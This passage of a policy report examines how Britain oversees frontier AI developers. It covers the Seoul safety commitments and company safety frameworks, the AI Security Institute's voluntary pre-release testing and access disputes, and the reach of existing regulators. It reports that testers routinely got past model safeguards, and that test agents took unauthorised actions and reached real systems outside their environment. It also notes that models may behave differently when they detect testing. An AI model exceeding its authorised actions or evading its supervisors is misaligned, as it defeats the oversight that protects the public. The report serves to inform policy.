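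Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

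Twenty companies have signed the commitments, including three from China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have not signed. These three have released powerful open-weight models, which people in Britain can download and run without dealing with the developer.

Each signatory had one firm deadline, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one by the end of that year. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the other eight signatories in its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung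 had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the eight may have published a framework since METR compiled the list, but they would still have missed the deadline.

The count of twelve is generous because it includes xAI, which published only a draft on the first day of the Paris summit. The draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI promised a final version within three months but took six.

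Ministers said in February 2024 that they would legislate only if they could not rely on every relevant company to keep its promises. Eight of the twenty signatories missed the commitment that is easiest to check, which was to publish a safety framework. A minister could fairly point out that most of the eight are well behind the frontier, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all published theirs. But the eight also include Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, to which that defence does not apply, and publication alone does not show whether the frameworks are any good.

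### From the Seoul text to a safety framework

Companies usually begin a framework by choosing a few kinds of catastrophe, commonly biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. For each one, they describe a capability that would make a model dangerous. They then choose tests meant to detect it, and safeguards that must be in place before they develop the model further or deploy it.

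Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal version as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a given level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the safeguards cannot reach it, the company pauses development or deployment until they can.

A voluntary safety framework can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would seriously help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring stricter safeguards, but it applied them anyway when it released the model, including filters against weapons questions and better protection for the model's weights. This is probably the best evidence for voluntary frameworks, because no law required the safeguards and the framework set out what staff should do when the tests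 were inconclusive.

However, Anthropic could add those safeguards and still sell the model. A framework is harder to follow when doing so would mean stopping work while competitors continue, and some companies have already written exceptions for this into their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. They also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. If a company does not publish a log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or a weakening of its commitments.

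### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without it. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Time magazine, which first reported the change, said the company would consider delaying development only if it believed both that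 it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. The argument is that if the most careful developer pauses, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the frontier models it needs for safety research.

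Anthropic had other reasons too. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped in 2023, and often didn't show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Some of the planned safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. It had also expected its example to encourage governments to adopt similar rules, but the US government had since turned against regulation.

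Critics replied that a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had kept its commitment while that was easy and dropped it as competition grew. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen a draft, told Time that he welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models.

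Kaplan's argument has some force, but Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the commitment in September 2023, and it could have foreseen that they would not wait. The argument about testing is stronger, because the company could only learn from experience how often its test results would be ambiguous. However, that is a much better reason to replace the thresholds with ones that are easier to measure than to make a pause depend on who is ahead.

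It is unclear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. Clause IV contains no exception for what competitors do, and continuing to develop a model because rivals would otherwise overtake the company is hard to reconcile with a promise "not to develop or deploy". But signatories may revise their approaches if they explain why, and Anthropic did. The Seoul text gives nobody, including ministers, the job of deciding whether a company has broken its commitments.

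### What the scores measure

Several groups have tried to measure how far companies have kept the commitments. Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework.

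The researchers took their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and did not score the frameworks against the Seoul clauses. Anthropic's score therefore does not mean that it kept a third of its promises, and a company could satisfy every clause and still score poorly. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison with what the industry already does is more useful. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

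Some of the detailed results relate to the Seoul commitments. Clause II covers thresholds, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. On clause IV, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Clause VI covers internal accountability, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

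The closest thing to a direct test of whether companies keep such promises comes from the United States. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers sixteen companies that signed up in three groups between July 2023 and July 2024. It scores each company's public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%.

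This is a close parallel because the eight commitments are nearly the same as the eight general practices at the start of the Seoul text, and ten of the sixteen companies also signed at Seoul. The six companies that scored highest, all at least 66%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The first companies to sign tended to do better than the later ones. Both of the larger groups of signatories had had more than fifteen months to comply, so the researchers suspected that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices. If they are right, the high scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

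Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Those eleven probably had some security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and a researcher who relies on public documents has to count undisclosed measures as missing.

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D-. The institute has campaigned for a pause in frontier development since 2023, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral, but its ranking is broadly similar to those of the academic studies.

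Public documents are good evidence of some failures, such as when a company promised a framework by February 2025 and has not published one. They are much weaker evidence that a company has kept its commitments, because it may not follow a well-written framework, and a company with a vague one may still be careful in practice. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework alone whether staff ran the tests properly or whether a manager overruled them.

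An independent reviewer with access to the company could find out more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three methods. A reviewer can grade the commitments as written, turn them into specific controls and check each one, or assess how mature the company's processes are. Grading the commitments as written is simplest, but the result is open to interpretation if they are vague. Checking specific controls is already familiar from financial auditing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because there were no standardised external audits. In Britain, a company still decides whether to let a reviewer in, whereas California and the European Union attach legal duties to frameworks of this kind.

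### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-known British complaint about the Seoul commitments was that Google did not publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. A model card is the document in which a developer normally reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google released the model on 25 March 2025. It described the release as experimental and at first limited it to paying subscribers, but within days anyone with a free account could use it.

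In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. Experts complained that the card was too thin to show whether Google was keeping its commitments, and that it did not mention the company's own safety framework. Google published a longer version on 28 April. Its reported results on dangerous capabilities showed that the model had reached none of the framework's critical levels but had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyber attacks, which outsiders would have wanted to know when the model was released in March.

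In an open letter on 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised the letter, and the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, who had led the Lords revolt over copyright. They called the release a dangerous precedent. They wanted Google to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say which governments and independent testers had examined each model and when.

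Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI and other outside testers. The reply gave no dates, so it did not show how much of the outside testing took place before the release.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about openness, but they would have struggled to prove a breach. Clause VII commits companies to public transparency but sets no deadline, and clause I requires a risk assessment before deployment but does not require companies to publish it. Google could therefore publish five weeks late and maintain that it had complied. Its defence that the model was experimental is weaker, because the Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases and millions of people could use this one. The letter had no formal consequence,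 because Google did not have to answer it and no regulator had anything to investigate.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Governments and companies made further promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November 2026. The call builds on the Seoul commitments and several other agreements (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

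Official lists differ on whether the United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) name the same six. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

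Britain probably signed the declaration. The Canadian page notes that it was still open to new endorsements, which would explain a longer list a day later. The Dutch text also matches the French one in a passage on "verification" where the Canadian text differs, so the Canadian page may reproduce an earlier version. There is some doubt because 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham joined the call and offered AISI's expertise, but does not mention a signature. The Dutch list is also incomplete, since it omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is on Canada's.

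OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed in Paris. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. Companies that signed in Seoul but not in Paris are still covered by their earlier commitments, which are voluntary.

The Paris Call adds to the Seoul commitments. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and the signatories agree to share information about serious incidents. Policymakers commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording on independent evaluation is as loose as before. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak. Scott noted that it was unclear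 how anyone would enforce it.

The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under their oversight. This is awkward for Britain, if it signed, because it has no authority with that role for frontier models. AISI cannot require compliance. Burnham's government would have to give a body that role before the commitment could have much effect in Britain, and less than a month later Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law on independent testing.

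Two days before Reynolds spoke, LaCasse reported another set of promises in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development", which grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland that autumn. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles. All five companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

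## How the AI Security Institute tests models without legal powers

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides whether outsiders examine its models. In Britain this is usually done by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others with their permission. Its staff have found many flaws that developers then fixed. But a company breaks no law if it refuses to give AISI access to a model or ignores the test results. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that AISI had not tested, and nearly six weeks passed before ministers could say they had secured access to the newest models.

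### Staff, money and models tested

AISI has more than 100 specialists, a large team for a government body of this kind. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI's predecessor, the 2023 taskforce, started with £100 million.

AISI's future spending is less clear. The latest Budget provided another £500 million, but the Prime Minister's Office gave only a single figure for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

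In a written answer of 28 October 2025, Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. AISI tests models before and after release, so the total does not show how many it tested before release.

### How AISI tested one model

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, is an old model but a useful example, because AISI and its American counterpart published an unusually full account of how they tested it.

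Anthropic gave both institutes access before the release. A company can provide access through its own servers, so testers can use the model without holding a copy. No law sets a notice period or specifies which version the company must provide, so the company has considerable influence over how long the tests last and how much they can reveal. The institutes warned in their report that their time and resources had been limited and that their findings were preliminary.

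The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They asked it questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, and had experts probe it more freely. They also compared it with other models, because the risk from a new model depends on how much it adds to what is already available.

The institutes found that they could routinely get round the safeguards they tested. Anthropic did not need their approval to release the model, and released it anyway. This was defensible, since Anthropic did not judge the model capable enough to seriously help someone cause a catastrophe, and other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses.

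The results became public on 19 November, four weeks after the model went on sale. The developer normally receives results first, and the government can see results that AISI never publishes. Some of this secrecy is justified because a full description of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. AISI also publishes some findings without naming the models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined two years of results in this way, so readers could follow the technology's progress but not tell which company had done badly.

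By 2025 some companies were giving AISI more access than their customers had. OpenAI, for example, provided versions of its models that did not refuse harmful requests, and let testers see the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations for misuse. A tester who gets a refusal from the ordinary version learns that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could have done without it. Someone who stole the model or found a new way past its safeguards might be able to use those capabilities.

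### What the tests cover

| Area | What AISI wants to know | How its staff test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Can the model find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them? | They set it separate tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Would it help someone make a weapon? | They compare its answers with those of experts, and study how much it helps people with laboratory work. |
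| Safeguards | Can a user get harmful help that the model should refuse? | They attack the safeguards as a determined criminal might. |
| Loss of control | Does the model act beyond its instructions, or evade the people supervising it? | They give it tools and a task, and record what it does. |

A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have run out of time or given it poor tools or instructions. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. This is why AISI does not certify models as safe.

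AISI kept loss of control in its remit when Peter Kyle renamed it and shifted its focus towards security. In a letter he promised to place in the libraries of both Houses, Kyle wrote that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

In July 2026, during four days of cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that AISI had not authorised and reached real systems outside the test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. This happened in a small minority of runs, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents had internet access and reduced safeguards, so the results do not show how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

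These tests took place several weeks after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. Early access might not have revealed the problem, because some behaviour appears only when testers give a model new tools and more freedom. The incident also reflected badly on the precautions of the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose test environment had failed to contain the agents. AISI was fairly open about this, and in a post that October it investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack nobody asked for.

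### Flaws that companies fixed before release

AISI's strongest evidence for voluntary testing is its work on safeguards. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to DSIT's last annual report, cited in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). This count does not show how serious the flaws were, but the companies have described some of them.

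OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI trained its monitoring system or enforced its rules. Anthropic wrote the same month that AISI and the American institute had found a way past its safeguards that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and that it had restructured part of the system instead of just blocking that one attack.

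Both companies had an interest in showing that the partnership worked, but their accounts are more credible because they admit that government testers found flaws the companies' own staff had missed.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. AISI's testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. The longer time would put off many amateurs. AISI still found a general way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though, and two models are too few to show how much of the improvement came from its advice.

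When MPs asked about AI safety, ministers cited this work in a written answer, saying AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". That is true of the cases above, but they were relatively easy ones for voluntary testing because the companies wanted strong safeguards and AISI provided expert help. Repairing the safeguards did not require a company to give up a product. There is no comparable public example of a company cancelling a profitable release because AISI objected.

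The tests also give the government early notice of new AI capabilities, whether or not companies change anything in response. In April 2026 AISI reported that a preview of Anthropic's first Mythos model was the first model to complete one of AISI's long simulated attacks. That month, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI could now do hacking work that had required rare expertise. Without its own testers, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's description of the model.

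AISI has also made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. They want AISI to build up a British testing industry and do more research, partly because AISI can no longer count on early access to models. If a company withdrew its models, the software would still be useful, but only to evaluators who had access to other models.

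### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These are broad partnership agreements, and testing is only one of several subjects they cover.

Anthropic agreed to explore how its models could improve public services and to keep working with AISI on AI capabilities and security risks. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British data centres and to share technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and agreed to do joint research with AISI, for instance on how to monitor a model's reasoning. The government mainly offered cooperation, including help in finding uses for AI in the public sector.

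None of the three is legally binding, so a company can stop sharing models or information without penalty.

Ministers may also be reluctant to complain because the same department negotiated over safety tests, public services and investment, often with the same executives. A minister who accused OpenAI of withholding a model would be criticising a company that the government hoped would pay for data centres.

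The memoranda still have some value because they give officials and company staff a reason to set up secure channels and agree how to handle confidential material, which is hard to do in the week before a launch. But more than eighteen months after signing its memorandum, Anthropic released its next Mythos model without giving it to AISI.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The model had relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The restricted release reduced the danger to the public, but a government would particularly want to examine a model with relaxed safeguards.

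The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts that the newspaper called this the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI. That claim needs some qualification, because Politico had reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies were not yet giving AISI access before release. By 2026, though, early access had become normal enough that a refusal was newsworthy.

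Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out. In the launch announcement, it wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible. The wording suggested that the decision was not entirely Anthropic's.

On 12 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because that was the simplest way to comply, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the defence think tank RUSI. The American government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

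On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan quotes a senior American official as saying that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this applied "because they're American companies".

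The same official said it had been American policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to new models. The Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, and it had received the Mythos preview in April. The American agencies may have finished their tests first in those cases. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official claimed.

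In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but the other reports identify only one model it withheld, Mythos 5.1.

In a letter of 7 September published by UK Parliament, Liam Byrne complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In his reply that month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's model.

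Anthropic faced no penalty because it had broken no law. The Cabinet Office did not even criticise it, and said that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic". When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, Andy Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", as reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The government's restraint was understandable, because a public quarrel might have lost AISI access to the next model as well, and ministers had no formal step to take instead.

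The Next Web quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, as saying that an institute which relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He thought it was a loss for safety in general, because AISI has more overall capacity than the American institute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more refusals as Washington came to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. He called it "unserious" to base a British strategy on AISI beyond the next two years.

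### Access resumes in October

McBride's prediction did not come true at once. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request, so American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI.

The next day, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep AISI's access. He mentioned discussions at the United Nations in New York and at the Dumfries House gathering. He said AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

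Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was much longer for Mythos 5.1, which had been in use since 1 September. On 12 October, Narayan did not say whether AISI had received it. The only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reports about the White House request.

Anthropic might have given AISI access if the decision had been its own. It had given AISI earlier models, and it may have been following a request from Washington that was difficult to turn down. But an arrangement that depends on a company's goodwill also depends on the company's home government. Britain recovered its access through diplomacy, and Washington could make the same request again before the next launch.

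By December relations looked normal again. When a Conservative MP asked about Anthropic and the United States, a Foreign Office minister replied that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, parliamentary exchange, 2026). The reply describes AISI's general practice but does not establish that it has tested every such model.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

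On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about where the technology was heading (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government published the letter the next day, after Burnham had read parts of it to the Liaison Committee.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with considerable uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which could have seriously harmful consequences.

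They were blunter about existing protections, writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The article also attributes to the letter the remark that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. The passages he read out are more cautious.

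A letter like this carries more weight than a campaigner's warning because the people who wrote it run an organisation that tests the models. It is still a judgement about the future, and they said how unsure they were. AISI would also gain money and influence if ministers took the risk more seriously, though that does not make the assessment wrong.

The letter also shows a limit of pre-release testing. If companies use AI to build better AI, the important developments happen inside the company, possibly months before there is a product to test. AISI could receive every finished model on time and still know little about how the company used earlier versions to build it. When Burnham called for independent verification the next day, he suggested placing outside experts inside the laboratories, who would currently need the companies' permission to enter.

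Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries, and the Prime Minister's Office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The office asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, though the companies could decline.

### Disclosure and action on a bad result

AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. Companies also do not have to disclose incidents or act when their own safety assessment differs from the government's, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in its November report.

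Disclosure can be hard to obtain, as a dispute over another evaluator's work shows. METR used internal Anthropic data to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic redacted parts of the published report, and on 27 November Byrne asked for the full version.

Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off". Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee willing to read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

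Byrne's distinction is a good one. Anthropic's concern is about competitors, and confidential disclosure would largely meet it, provided the committee could keep the document secure. Anthropic's worry about this was reasonable, since MPs and their staff do not work under the same security as a laboratory. The government could have offered to have AISI read the document instead, but AISI has no more right to it than the committee does.

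If AISI found a severe danger in an unreleased model, it could tell the developer and warn ministers. Ministers could then call the developer's chief executive, speak to the American government or go public. This pressure might well work, because few companies would want to release a model after a government had called it dangerous, and their customers and insurers would notice. The pressure would be much weaker if the evidence was ambiguous, as it often is, or if the developer thought AISI had misread its test results. There is no procedure for settling such disagreements, and the launch would go ahead unless the company chose to delay it.

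In October, Narayan appealed to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Reed asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. That decision suggests that the most careful developers may stop without an order. The minister's reply did not credit AISI with any part in the decision, and Anthropic does not need permission from anyone in Britain to end the pause.

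## What existing regulators and laws can require of AI developers

Ministers who resist a frontier AI law usually reply that Britain already regulates AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, told the Lords that the government's sector-led policy is a "context-based approach" that regulates AI at the point of use. Jonathan Reynolds made the same argument on 6 December when he called compulsory outside testing "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*.

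No British law exempts a company because it used AI, but a law can apply to an AI company without addressing the risks that distinguish frontier models. For example, a developer could train a model that is very good at attacking power stations, use it only internally, and quite possibly comply with every law in the table below.

| Law and enforcer | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Main penalties | Does it reach training, internal use or release? |
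|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection: Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Use of personal data | Organisations that decide how to use the data, and those that process it for them, including some foreign ones | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and orders to stop | Training and internal use, where they involve personal data. No veto over release. |
| Competition: Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Cartels, abuse of market power, some mergers | Companies that affect British markets | 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA can block mergers. | Only where competition is at stake |
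| Consumer protection: CMA | Misleading or unfair treatment of consumers | Businesses that deal with consumers | 10% of worldwide turnover | What a company tells customers at release and afterwards |
| Online safety: Ofcom | Illegal content, or content harmful to children | Platforms where users share content, search engines, pornography sites | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and court orders to restrict access | No. It covers services that use a model. |
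| Financial services: Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulated financial business | Authorised firms and their senior managers | Unlimited fines, loss of permission to trade | No. It covers a bank's use of a model. |
| Product safety: several regulators and local councils | An unsafe product on the market | Manufacturers, importers, sellers | Recalls, fines, prison | Mostly physical goods that contain AI, and medical software |
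| Negligence: the civil courts | Harm caused by carelessness | Anyone who owes the victim a duty of care | Compensation | Any stage in principle, but only after harm |

### Data protection reaches training

Data protection law applies earliest in a model's development. William Malcolm of the ICO told MPs and peers that his office's remit runs from model training to the health app on someone's phone, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Frontier developers can hardly avoid data protection law, because they train on web text, which is full of information about identifiable people.

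The ICO has used this power or threatened to use it. *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business) reported that by October 2026 ten leading developers of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other companies build products) had made or promised changes to their data protection practices after the ICO intervened. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) traced the changes to a call for evidence by the regulator.

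This is the best recent evidence for the government's position. The companies' promises resemble the Seoul commitments, but the ICO can investigate and fine a company whose practices break the underlying law, whether or not it made a promise. The regulator has also started to warn companies about AI agents. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said the ICO's Richard Nevinson (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

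The law can also bind companies with no office in Britain. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company, about £7.5 million for collecting photographs of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that British data protection law did apply, and sent the case back. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore slightly overstated the limits of British law in November 2026 when it described American and Chinese developers as beyond Britain's jurisdictional reach. But more than three years after the fine, the ICO was still in litigation over whether it had the power to impose it.

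The ICO is also gaining powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to compel witnesses and to make a company pay for a technical report by an outside expert. Malcolm said this would let his staff "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models. It is probably the closest thing in British law to a compulsory audit of a frontier developer.

However, the audit would have to concern personal data. The ICO could object to a chatbot revealing a patient's medical history, but not to it explaining how to make a nerve agent. Even where personal data is involved, the law is hard to apply to models. For example, people have a right to have their data erased, but Malcolm told the committee that a model cannot simply delete what it learned in training, so regulators have to consider whether filters and blocks are an adequate substitute. He accepted that there were "open questions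 around foundation models" that the government was considering.

### Online safety and the Grok investigation

Ofcom's powers begin much later in a model's life cycle. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the same hearing that Ofcom regulates AI "at the deployment and use-case level". The Online Safety Act 2023 covers particular kinds of service and content, which do not include a model on a developer's own servers.

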